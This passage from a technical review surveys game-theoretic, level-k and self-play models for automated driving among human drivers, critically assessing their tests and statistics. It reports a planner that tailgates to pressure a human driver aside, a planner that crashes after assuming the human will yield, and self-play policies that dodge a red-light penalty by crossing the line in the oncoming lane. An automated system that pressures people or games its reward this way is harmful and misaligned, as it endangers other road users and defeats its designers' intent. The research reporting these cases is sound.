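The strategic game is small enough to solve on a grid because it describes the two cars with four numbers instead of the usual eight: the distance between them along the road, their difference in speed, and each car's position across the road. It assumes that the highway is straight, that the human drives at about 30 m/s, and that the cars can reach any permitted sideways speed immediately. The grid has 75 × 12 × 12 × 21 = 226,800 points, compared with 25.6 billion for the full two-car grid.

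The program works backwards from the last move, as in any feedback game, but the human doesn't always choose the best response. If $Q_H$ is what an action is worth to the human, including its later consequences, the probability of that action is

$$P(a_H\mid s,a_A)\propto e^{\beta Q_H(s,a_A,a_H)},$$

where $s$ is the simplified situation and $a_A$ is the automated car's action. Better actions are more likely, and a higher $\beta$ makes the human more predictable. In the overtaking test described below, the car overtook at $\beta=1$ but stayed behind when $\beta$ was below 0.3.

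The result is a table of values $V_A(s)$, which tells the tactical planner how good each situation is for the automated car over the next five seconds. The tactical planner maximises

$$r_0+r_1+\dots+r_5+V_A(s_5),$$

where $r_t$ is the car's payoff after $t$ tenths of a second and $s_5$ is the simplified form of the situation it reaches after half a second. The value table supplies what simple one-move games leave out, namely what the next situation is worth. Fisac and colleagues computed it beforehand, so the car only has to look values up while driving.

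### Pressing a driver to move over

In the overtaking test, the automated car starts behind a slower human driver in the left lane. Both prefer that lane. With the tactical planner alone, the automated car accelerates, then brakes and stays behind. With a simpler strategic game in which the human never leaves the lane, the automated car moves right, passes and returns to the left lane. It reaches almost 40 m/s during the maneuver, about 5 m/s above its target speed.

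When the strategic game allows the human to change lanes, the automated car first drives up close behind the human. The table gives this position a high value because the model predicts the human will have a reason to move over. If the human moves over, the car passes on the left; otherwise, it changes lanes and passes on the right.

Fisac and colleagues call this strategy "tailgating". In response to worries about aggression, they say that the behaviour depends on the payoffs and that a designer can penalise a car for making others manoeuvre abruptly. They are right, but the example shows how easily an acceptable-looking goal, such as being ahead of a slower car, can lead to behaviour few people would want. The human driver was simulated, so the test gives no evidence that a real driver would move over instead of braking.

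Fisac and colleagues then tested whether the planner with the strategic game did better only because it planned further ahead. They extended the tactical planner's horizon to 2 s and started its search from several paths, but it still failed to overtake. Behind a human driving steadily at 24 m/s, it had to brake abruptly because it kept predicting that the human would accelerate out of its way. The researchers attribute this to the assumption that the human knows the car's plan. The abrupt braking supports their explanation, but 2 s is much less than the strategic game's 5 s, so the shorter horizon may still explain the failure to overtake.

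In a related and more worrying test, Fisac and colleagues added a term that estimates how each small change in the car's path would alter the human's response, as in Sadigh and colleagues' method. In a difficult merge, the car then cut in before passing the human, and the two collided. The car merged safely without the term. Its plan with the term had relied on the human making way in advance, much as the selfish leader's plan did in Burger and colleagues' lane change.

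The planner ran in real time with its precomputed table, except when Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical horizon to 2 s. They restrict it to two cars because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. A second human driver would add a distance, a speed difference and a position across the road to the grid's variables. At the same resolution, this would multiply the number of grid points by 18,900, to about 4.3 billion.

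### A platoon that plays one game at a time

Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues applied the method to four automated trucks and a human-driven car in *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*. The trucks follow one another closely, ideally 9 m apart, to reduce air resistance. A car that cuts in between them disrupts this spacing, but its driver may have a good reason to do so.

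Only the truck nearest behind the car plays the game with it, so the game has two players even though there are five vehicles. The leading truck plans first and passes its path to the truck behind it, which treats that path as fixed when planning its own, and so on down the line.

The researchers tested the trucks in a driving simulator, where a person steered the car with a keyboard. In one scenario, the driver was overtaking the platoon when a countdown warned of an oncoming car. The truck using the game model slowed early and opened a gap. A truck planning only half a second ahead braked once the driver began to move in, and in a more urgent version it almost hit the car. In another scenario, the driver was passing an off-ramp, and the truck closed its gap slightly to discourage cutting in.

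These responses differ because of the payoffs as well as the longer horizon. Stefansson and colleagues gave the truck a very large penalty for a crash between the human's car and the oncoming one. They warn that without this penalty, the truck might close the gap and block the driver's escape.

They also acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. They recorded the human's driving with the long-horizon truck and replayed it with the other truck, so the driver couldn't respond to that truck. They report similar results when they recorded with the other truck and replayed the driving with the long-horizon one. They leave games with several human drivers to future work.

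### Any number of players, without a grid

Li, Sojoudi and colleagues also solve a feedback game, but they model motion in detail, without a grid. Their method allows any number of players, who act in a fixed order at every step. It starts with the last player at the last step, works back to the first player, and then does the same for the step before. Each player's problem includes the responses of everyone who acts afterward, in the same step or a later one.

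The method combines the KKT conditions for all these problems into one large system of equations. It solves the system with a version of Newton's method, which starts from a guess, solves a linear approximation of the equations, and repeats from the improved guess. Each round amounts to solving a linear-quadratic game, a much easier kind of game in which the cars' motion is linear and their costs are quadratic.

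To calculate how a leader can influence a follower, the method needs the slope of the follower's response, meaning how much it changes when the leader's action changes slightly. Limits on the follower's choice can create corners where no slope exists. In the researchers' own small example, a player wants to match a control $u$ to a number $x$ but cannot make $u$ negative. The best response is $u=\max(0,x)$, which has a corner at zero. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues replace each either-or condition with one in which the product equals a small number $\rho$. Worked through for this example, that gives

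$$u=\tfrac12\Big(x+\sqrt{x^2+2\rho}\Big),$$

a smooth curve that approaches the original response as $\rho$ shrinks towards zero.

The solution is local and approximate. "Local" means the same as in Branch and Play, but applies to the action at each step instead of the whole plan. The initial guess can therefore determine whether the method finds a merge ahead of the mainline car or behind it. The solution also applies only near the computed path, whereas a grid covers every situation.

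"Approximate" refers to the players' responses. With three players, the first needs to know how the second's response changes, which depends on the curvature of the third's response. Each additional player requires a higher derivative, and long horizons make this worse. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues keep only the slope of each response, treating it as a straight line near the current path. They concede that the resulting strategy could differ from the true feedback solution. They also can't readily calculate the error, because that would require the higher derivatives they dropped.

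Their experiment has two cars on a road where two lanes merge into one, and a horizon of 20 steps. The leader wants to reach a certain lateral position and match the other car's speed, and both cars must keep a safe distance and stay on the road. Over ten random starting positions, the error in the equations shrank exponentially once the method got close to a solution. The method also recovered from an initial guess in which the leader drove off the road, and found a valid path by the sixth round. They report no computing times.

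The merge was also easy. The follower's costs cover only its heading and the effort of steering, braking and accelerating, so it isn't rewarded for going first. The experiment shows that the method can solve the equations of a merge with realistic motion, but it doesn't test a merge in which both drivers want the gap.

### Four cars in a chain

*Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations* (Khan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the same straight-line responses with more cars, in games where some vehicles lead others and some choose simultaneously. In the simulation, Vehicle 3 joins a convoy of Vehicles 1, 2 and 4, and each vehicle plans 5 s ahead in ten steps.

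They solved the merge with four arrangements of leaders and followers. In one, Vehicle 1 chooses first, followed in turn by Vehicles 3, 2 and 4. In another, all four choose simultaneously. Whenever Vehicle 1 led Vehicle 3, Vehicle 1 accelerated and stayed in front. When the two chose simultaneously, Vehicle 1 let Vehicle 3 merge ahead of it. The order of play determined which vehicle went first, as in the two-driver merge with invented payoffs.

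To handle the extra cars, the method uses simpler rules. Leaders commit to their whole paths at the start, so this is an open-loop game with many steps rather than a feedback game. The method also allows only equality constraints, so it can't impose a strict speed limit or minimum distance. It discourages collisions with a penalty instead.

Khan and colleagues give no computing time for the merge, but they do for a physical test in which one robot guards another from a third. The program replanned 93 times, looking one second ahead each time, and took an average of 13.6 milliseconds per plan. That is fast enough for driving, but the robots' game had quadratic costs and the planner treated their motion as linear. The researchers say their method is exact for such games and can solve them in a single round. The convoy merge has neither simplification, so it would probably take longer.

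### How much of the objection remains

| Method | Players | Looks ahead | Test | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger and colleagues | 2 | 6 s | Simulation | None given |
| Fisac and colleagues | 2 | 5.5 s in total | Simulation | Real time, using a precomputed table |
| Stefansson and colleagues | 2, with three more trucks nearby | 5.5 s in total | Driving simulator | None given |
| Li, Sojoudi and colleagues | 2 | 20 steps | Simulation | None given |
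| Khan and colleagues, convoy | 4 | 5 s | Simulation | None given |
| Khan and colleagues, robots | 3 | 1 s | Physical robots | 13.6 ms per plan |

Computers can solve these games beyond the supposed limit of two or three drivers. Khan and colleagues solved a chain of four, and neither their method nor Li, Sojoudi and colleagues' is limited to that number. The computation also grows far more slowly than on a grid. In Li, Sojoudi and colleagues' method, the number of unknowns grows roughly with the square of the number of cars and in proportion to the number of steps. Going from two cars to four therefore roughly quadruples the number of unknowns, whereas on a grid it squares the number of points. Solving the larger system still takes more than four times as long, and neither method is guaranteed to find the best solution.

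The limit roughly matches what engineers have shown on highways. No published work appears to report solving a feedback leader-follower game with four or more cars and conflicting aims fast enough for driving. Branch and Play handles more vehicles in real time, but only when they share their plans and affect one another through collision avoidance alone. The critics' remark was fair in 2016, when Sadigh and colleagues were first planning with a model of a single human's response.

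A timed version of the convoy merge would answer part of the question, particularly if its drivers could respond at every step. It would not solve the problem Fisac and colleagues found with two cars, where their car collided because its planner predicted that a human driver would make way. A faster computer would have made the same prediction.

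## Models without a leader: level-k reasoning and simultaneous play

Li, Oyler and colleagues could run their own leaderless method with up to 30 cars because they didn't require the drivers' plans to form an equilibrium. Each driver holds a belief, possibly wrong, about how the others think. Other researchers have kept the equilibrium and dropped only the leader, or have trained simulated drivers against one another until they can share a road.

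### Levels of reasoning

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 driver follows a fixed rule and ignores what other drivers might choose. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver to level-1 drivers, and so on. Li and colleagues stop at level 2, citing experiments in which people very rarely reasoned at level 3.

The two-driver merge shows how this works. Suppose level-0 drivers carry on regardless, so the merging driver goes and the mainline driver holds. The payoffs in the merge table then give these choices:

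| Level | Merging driver | Mainline driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes | Holds |
| 1 | Waits, expecting the other to hold | Yields, expecting the other to go |
| 2 | Goes, expecting the other to yield | Holds, expecting the other to wait |

A level-2 merging driver and a level-1 mainline driver are compatible because one goes and the other yields. But two level-1 drivers both yield, and two level-2 drivers both go and crash. The same mismatches occur in a Stackelberg model when both drivers act as followers or both act as leaders.

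The results also depend on the level-0 rule. If level-0 merging drivers stay in their lane instead, the merging driver waits and the mainline driver holds at every level.

### Training one driver at a time

A best response is harder to find on a busy road, where drivers decide again and again, than in a table with four outcomes. Li and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn the most reward over time.

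They first write the level-0 rule. On their three-lane highway, a level-0 driver brakes when the car ahead is getting near, brakes hard when it is close and getting closer, and otherwise keeps the same speed and lane. They then train one driver in traffic made up entirely of level-0 drivers. Once its average reward stops improving, its policy (the rule that links what it observes to what it does) becomes the level-1 policy. Training a new driver among only level-1 drivers then gives the level-2 policy.

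The reward combines speed, a comfortable gap, little effort and a very large penalty when another car enters the driver's safe zone. The simulated driver doesn't measure distances exactly. It observes five nearby cars: the one ahead, and the nearest ones in front and behind in each adjacent lane. Each is close (up to 21 m), nominal (up to 42 m) or far, and each is approaching, keeping its distance or moving away. With the driver's own lane, that makes eleven observations with three possible values each, so the driver can distinguish at most

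$$3^{11}=177{,}147$$

situations. A table with seven actions for each situation has about 1.24 million entries, however many cars are on the road. By comparison, a single move by 30 drivers with seven actions each has more than $10^{25}$ possible outcomes.

The other drivers' policies don't change during training, so the learner faces a problem with one decision-maker. Extra cars slow the simulation roughly in proportion to their number, because the program has to move each one, but they don't add layers of optimisation.

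This saving has drawbacks. The driver can't distinguish a car 22 m ahead from one 41 m ahead, and can't see a car directly behind. The learning method is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve, but not the best policy overall. Because each level learns to respond to the level below, training never tests how well drivers of the same level interact.

### Simulated traffic as a test for automated cars

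Li and colleagues built this traffic mainly to find weaknesses in automated-driving controllers before road tests, and they tried two controllers in it. The first was a leader-follower controller adapted from Yoo and Langari's model. It treated the test car as the leader and two other cars as followers, and it added braking and acceleration to the original lane changes. The second used a decision tree to compare all 49 sequences of two actions, assuming that every other car would keep its speed and lane.

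Neither controller had a safe-zone violation in level-0 traffic, where nobody else changes lanes. The researchers then mixed 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, proportions they took from an experiment on strategic thinking. They ran 10,000 simulations of 200 seconds for each number of cars. Both controllers had frequent violations in the mixed traffic. The rate rose with the number of cars at first, then fell once the road was too crowded for many lane changes.

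The decision tree was safer and faster than the leader-follower controller, though it needed more computing time. This is weak evidence against leader-follower games, because the controllers also had different payoffs. The decision tree used the reward with the very large penalty for a violation, whereas in Yoo and Langari's payoffs the value of open road could outweigh the penalty for a collision. A fairer test would give both controllers the same payoffs.

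Many violations occurred when the test car and another car moved into the same lane at the same time. Human drivers make this mistake too, but it is harder to recover from in the simulation because cars cannot abandon a lane change.

The researchers also used the simulated traffic to tune the decision tree. With 20 cars, adjusting two settings reduced the share of runs with a violation from 31.8% to 27.5%. The lower figure still means a violation about every 14 km at 80 km/h, and the safe zone is only 6 m by 2 m, little larger than a car. An engineer can use such numbers to compare two settings, but not to judge how safe a controller would be on a real road unless the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

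### A comparison with 4,003 recorded drivers

Albaba and Yildiz tested that resemblance. They replaced the table with a neural network, which can estimate the value of an action in situations that did not come up in training. Their simulated driver observes up to nine surrounding cars on a five-lane road. Even with coarse distances and speeds, this gives about 1.9 billion possible situations. A second version uses the exact values. They trained drivers up to level 3 in traffic with up to 125 other cars. Each level took about 20 hours on a single computer with a graphics card.

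They then compared the policies with recordings of 2,168 drivers on US Highway 101 and 1,835 on Interstate 80, both in California. They used the Highway 101 data to choose the ranges of distance and acceleration in the model, but did not train the policies on either recording. This is a strength, because the model could not memorise what the recorded drivers did.

For each recorded driver, Albaba and Yildiz took every situation the driver had been in at least three times and counted how often the driver chose each of the seven actions. They compared these frequencies with the model's probabilities using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which adds up the frequencies and the probabilities action by action and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. If chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time, the model fails for that situation. Otherwise, they count a success.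 They repeated the comparison using only situations the driver had been in at least five times.

| Model and minimum number of visits | Highway 101 | Interstate 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact observations, 3 visits | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| Exact observations, 5 visits | 72.7% | 64.5% |
| Coarse observations, 3 visits | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Coarse observations, 5 visits | 34.8% | 41.9% |
| Random choice, 3 visits | 34.0% | 14.9% |
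| Random choice, 5 visits | 20.5% | 6.3% |

The percentages are averages over drivers. The last two rows are calculated from the differences that Albaba and Yildiz report. The 77% and 72% that they highlight come from the version with exact observations and the lower minimum.

A success in this test means only that the data did not contradict the model, and three visits are too little data to rule out many models. Suppose a driver kept a steady speed on all three visits, and the model gives that action a probability of 40%. The chance of this happening is $0.4^3=6.4\%$, so the model passes, even though it gives a 60% probability to the driver doing something else on each visit. Every model in the table scored lower when the minimum rose to five visits, as expected from a stricter test.

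The errors were also large in the successful cases. Albaba and Yildiz report an average error of 0.71 for exact observations on Highway 101. They define it as a mean over the actions, but with seven actions a mean could not exceed 0.29, so the figure is probably a sum. If so, the model put about a third of its probability on the wrong actions even in the successful cases.

The baseline is very easy to beat. It chooses uniformly among seven actions, so it brakes hard as often as it keeps its speed and changes lanes in two moves out of seven, which no real driver does. Albaba and Yildiz explain that another model would need to assign probabilities to the same actions, or the comparison would be unclear. That is a practical difficulty, but a simple rule such as "usually keep your speed, and brake if the car ahead is close" could meet both conditions and would be much harder to beat.

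The coarse version beat random choice by only six points on Highway 101 with three visits. This matters for the argument about computation because the coarse view kept the original table small. The version with exact observations did far better, but it relies on a neural network to generalise across an unlimited number of situations. I think the results show that level-k policies capture some aspects of ordinary highway driving. They provide less evidence about contested merges, which are rare and so seldom provide the repeated visits the test needs.

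### Where the bottom level comes from

Every level depends on the one below it, so an unrealistic level-0 rule affects the whole hierarchy. Researchers have used different rules. Li and colleagues' level-0 drivers never speed up, while Albaba and Yildiz's accelerate when the road ahead is clear. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021) lists further options, such as choosing at random or always taking the same action. In the paper's own merging model, a level-0 driver on the ramp becomes more likely to try to merge as the lane runs out.

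In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) doubt that human drivers would use only such simple rules. They propose two richer kinds of level-0 driver. An accommodating driver waits if waiting looks safe enough and otherwise proceeds, while a non-accommodating driver proceeds if that looks safe enough and otherwise waits. Neither considers what other drivers want, but both can change their decision as the situation develops.

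The models were tested on 1,678 encounters between turning and oncoming vehicles at intersections in Canada and Germany. A level-1 driver who responds to these richer level-0 drivers matched 51% to 65% of the encounters, depending on the dataset and the direction of the turn, compared with 18% to 44% for a conventional level-k model.

The richer rules therefore seem to help, but the accommodating rule alone matched 82% to 92% of the encounters, more than the level-1 model built on it. Turning drivers usually have to give way, so a rule with no strategic reasoning can predict most of what they do. Sarkar and colleagues also point out that the accommodating and non-accommodating rules together account for every encounter, but this is easier to achieve when one rule favors waiting, the other favors proceeding, and the researchers can adjust each driver's risk tolerance to fit.

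### Wrong guesses about other drivers' levels

Sarkar and colleagues object more broadly that Nash, Stackelberg and level-k models all assume that drivers agree about what kind of reasoning everyone is using. A level-1 driver predicts the other drivers wrongly if they are also level-1, just as a leader does if the other driver also acts as a leader.

Köprülü and Yıldız measured the effects of such mistakes by simulating a merge modelled on Interstate 80, with one highway lane, a ramp and 4 to 28 cars. They ran 1,050 simulations for each combination of driver and traffic and counted how often the test driver crashed.

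| Traffic | Level-1 driver | Level-2 driver | Level-3 driver | Driver who switches levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level below the driver | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% | – |
| Same level as the driver | 20.7% | 6.9% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Mixed, levels 0 to 3 | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 1.5% |

The level-1 driver, trained only among level-0 drivers, did well in that traffic and very badly elsewhere. In mixed traffic, about 90% of its crashes were into the car in front, apparently because it had learned to rely on the cars ahead behaving like level-0 drivers.

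The last column shows Köprülü and Yıldız's remedy, which also answers the objection that people don't reason at one fixed level. They first trained level-1, level-2 and level-3 policies as usual. They then trained another driver that only chooses, every half-second, which of these policies to use. It bases this choice on what it can see at that moment and doesn't keep a record of each car's past behaviour, so the method still works in crowded traffic.

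This driver crashed least, but it had also trained in mixed traffic, while the others had each trained in traffic of a single level. Some of its advantage may come from that broader experience rather than from switching levels. Training an ordinary driver in mixed traffic and letting it choose its accelerations and merges directly would test this. Köprülü and Yıldız call the new model more realistic because it crashes less, but it still crashed in 1.5% of runs, and fewer crashes don't show that human drivers change levels.

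### Adding human data and driving styles

A more recent model, *CHARMS* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025), uses human driving in the training itself. The researchers first trained one level-1 policy and eight level-2 policies for a three-lane highway. The eight differ in whether they favour speed or safety and in how they treat other drivers, which can be competitive, egoistic, prosocial or altruistic. An altruistic driver's reward, for instance, depends heavily on whether a move forces the drivers behind to brake. The researchers then adjusted each policy to imitate recorded drivers on German highways, with a penalty for moving too far from its original style.

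They tested the fast, egoistic version among 20 cars controlled by a standard car-following rule. Its collision rate was 0.4%, compared with 2.3% for an earlier level-k model and 2.2% for a model that only imitated human drivers. They give no collision figures for a Stackelberg controller because its safety constraints were built in. That controller drove more slowly, averaging 24 m/s instead of 29 m/s.

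The same policies can also simulate the surrounding traffic, with two settings that let an engineer make the mix of driving styles more or less aggressive. Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of simulated traffic, and theirs came closest to the German recordings in speeds while following another car and in gaps during lane changes. But the comparison favoured their model because they had adjusted the policies to recordings from the same dataset, and recordings from another country would be a harder test.

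### An equilibrium for eight cars at once

Level-k models avoid solving for an equilibrium, but a program can instead search for one directly, without making any driver the leader. Having no leader suits traffic in which drivers often change speed at almost the same time. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, by Zhiyuan Zhang and Panagiotis Tsiotras, takes this approach with up to eight cars that start in two adjacent lanes. Every driver wants to be in the left lane and also gains by getting ahead of the others.

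The solution concept is a generalised Nash equilibrium. "Generalised" means that each driver's available moves depend on the others' choices, because two cars can't occupy the same space.

Each car's plan covers 20 steps, with four numbers for its motion and two for its controls at each step, so each car adds 120 unknowns and eight cars have 960. The method combines every driver's KKT conditions into one system of equations and solves it with Newton's method. Because no driver's problem is nested inside another's, an extra car makes the system larger but doesn't add a level of nesting. The number of constraints that keep the cars apart grows with the number of pairs, from 80 for two cars to 2,240 for eight. Zhang and Tsiotras expect this growth to limit the method to a moderate number of cars.

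A set of paths can satisfy the KKT conditions without being an equilibrium, just as the top of a mountain pass is level without being the lowest point nearby. The program therefore checks whether each driver's cost rises in every direction the constraints allow. If the check fails during the search, the program alters the next step to move away from such points.

For each number of cars, the tests covered 100 merges with random starting positions. The program often failed the check when it searched from only one initial guess. With up to ten random guesses, it found a verified equilibrium in every merge with two to seven cars and in 98% of merges with eight. It was faster than two established solvers at every size tested. On a track with four miniature race cars, it typically computed a plan in less than 130 milliseconds.

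The solver handles more cars than any of the leader-follower methods that let drivers compete for a gap. But it computes open-loop paths and finds only local equilibria, so a driver might still do better by dropping back and joining behind a different car.

### Which equilibrium the drivers choose

Removing the leader brings back the problem of multiple equilibria. In the two-driver merge, go/yield and wait/hold are both equilibria, and with eight cars there can be many more. If four cars start in each lane and nobody overtakes within a lane, the two queues can combine in 70 orders. Starting positions rule out many of these, but several may remain, each with its own local equilibrium.

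Zhang and Tsiotras's program keeps the first verified equilibrium it finds, so a random initial guess can decide who goes ahead. This is harmless if one computer plans for every car, but if each car runs its own program, the merging car may find go/yield while the mainline car finds wait/hold. The merging car then goes, the mainline car holds, and they crash, although each is following its part of a valid equilibrium. Having a leader removes this ambiguity if the drivers agree on who it is.

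Engineers still reduce traffic to pairs of cars when the model has no leader. *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (Nour, Sarkar and Zaki, 2026) models a car leaving a closed lane as a simultaneous game with the nearest car behind it in the next lane. Both cars' paths cover six seconds, and the program solves the game again every two seconds. In a simulation of a motorway near Dublin, the method reduced conflicts by 35% compared with standard lane-changing models. The result suggests that two-driver games can be useful in heavy traffic, but they leave out the other drivers for the same reasons as leader-follower games do.

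### Drivers that learn together

The largest simulations now use self-play, which *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines as having one shared policy choose every car's actions based on what that car can observe. Level-k training keeps the other drivers fixed while one learns, whereas in self-play they all improve together. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does. The disadvantage, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), is that each driver's learning changes the environment for all the others, so the policy is always adapting to changing conditions.

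The method scales easily to many drivers and many moves. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with 32 drivers at a time in an area 200 m square. Each driver chose a new action every tenth of a second for up to 40 seconds, or as many as 400 moves. Their main model trained on 57 years of driving experience in 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. Gigaflow, the 2025 system they were following, was reported to drive more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

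To see how the drivers settle who goes first, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. In each encounter, the two cars would have collided if they had kept a constant speed, but none did. The car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, contrary to the usual rule. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the drivers, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

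The drivers had learned to choose between the two equilibria without a leader, presumably by using the cars' positions and speeds, but their convention differed from the human one. They had no reason to learn the human rule, because the reward didn't take stop lines into account in this situation. They also sometimes got around rules that the reward did include. For instance, it penalised crossing the stop line at a red light, and some cars avoided the penalty by driving past the line in the oncoming lane.

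A private convention works only among drivers who share it. In tests with cars controlled by other programs, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake despite an oncoming car. Both cars braked, and neither did anything to end the stand-off. In other tests, the policy steered its car into an occupied lane, and the car already there hit it. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. During training, the other car ran the same policy and would probably have made room. Their models scored far below Gigaflow on standard tests, so some of these failures may come from less successful training rather than a limit of self-play.

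*SPACeR* (2025) identifies the same risk more generally: a policy that earns high rewards in self-play may be unable to coordinate safely with people. It proposes rewarding the policy for resembling a model trained on human driving. Even a little human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested policies among cars that followed a standard driving rule. With 100 training maps, self-play alone led to collisions in 34.6% of tests. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 22.4%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 25.5%. Using more maps had a larger effect, and self-play alone with 50,000 maps led to collisions in 7.6% of tests.

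Researchers are also making the simulated traffic more varied. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, giving each its own movements, rewards and goals. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that performance keeps rising with more training experience and that driving skills learned in simulation carry over to real-world sensor data.

Engineers can train such a policy without computing an equilibrium, but they can't assume that the result is one. They could check by adapting the level-k training step, freezing the shared policy, filling the road with cars that use it, and training one new driver to do as well as possible in that traffic. If the new driver got a much higher reward than the others, perhaps by pushing into gaps because everyone else makes room, the shared policy would not be an equilibrium. The same experiment would show how easily an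 impatient human could exploit cars that drive this way.
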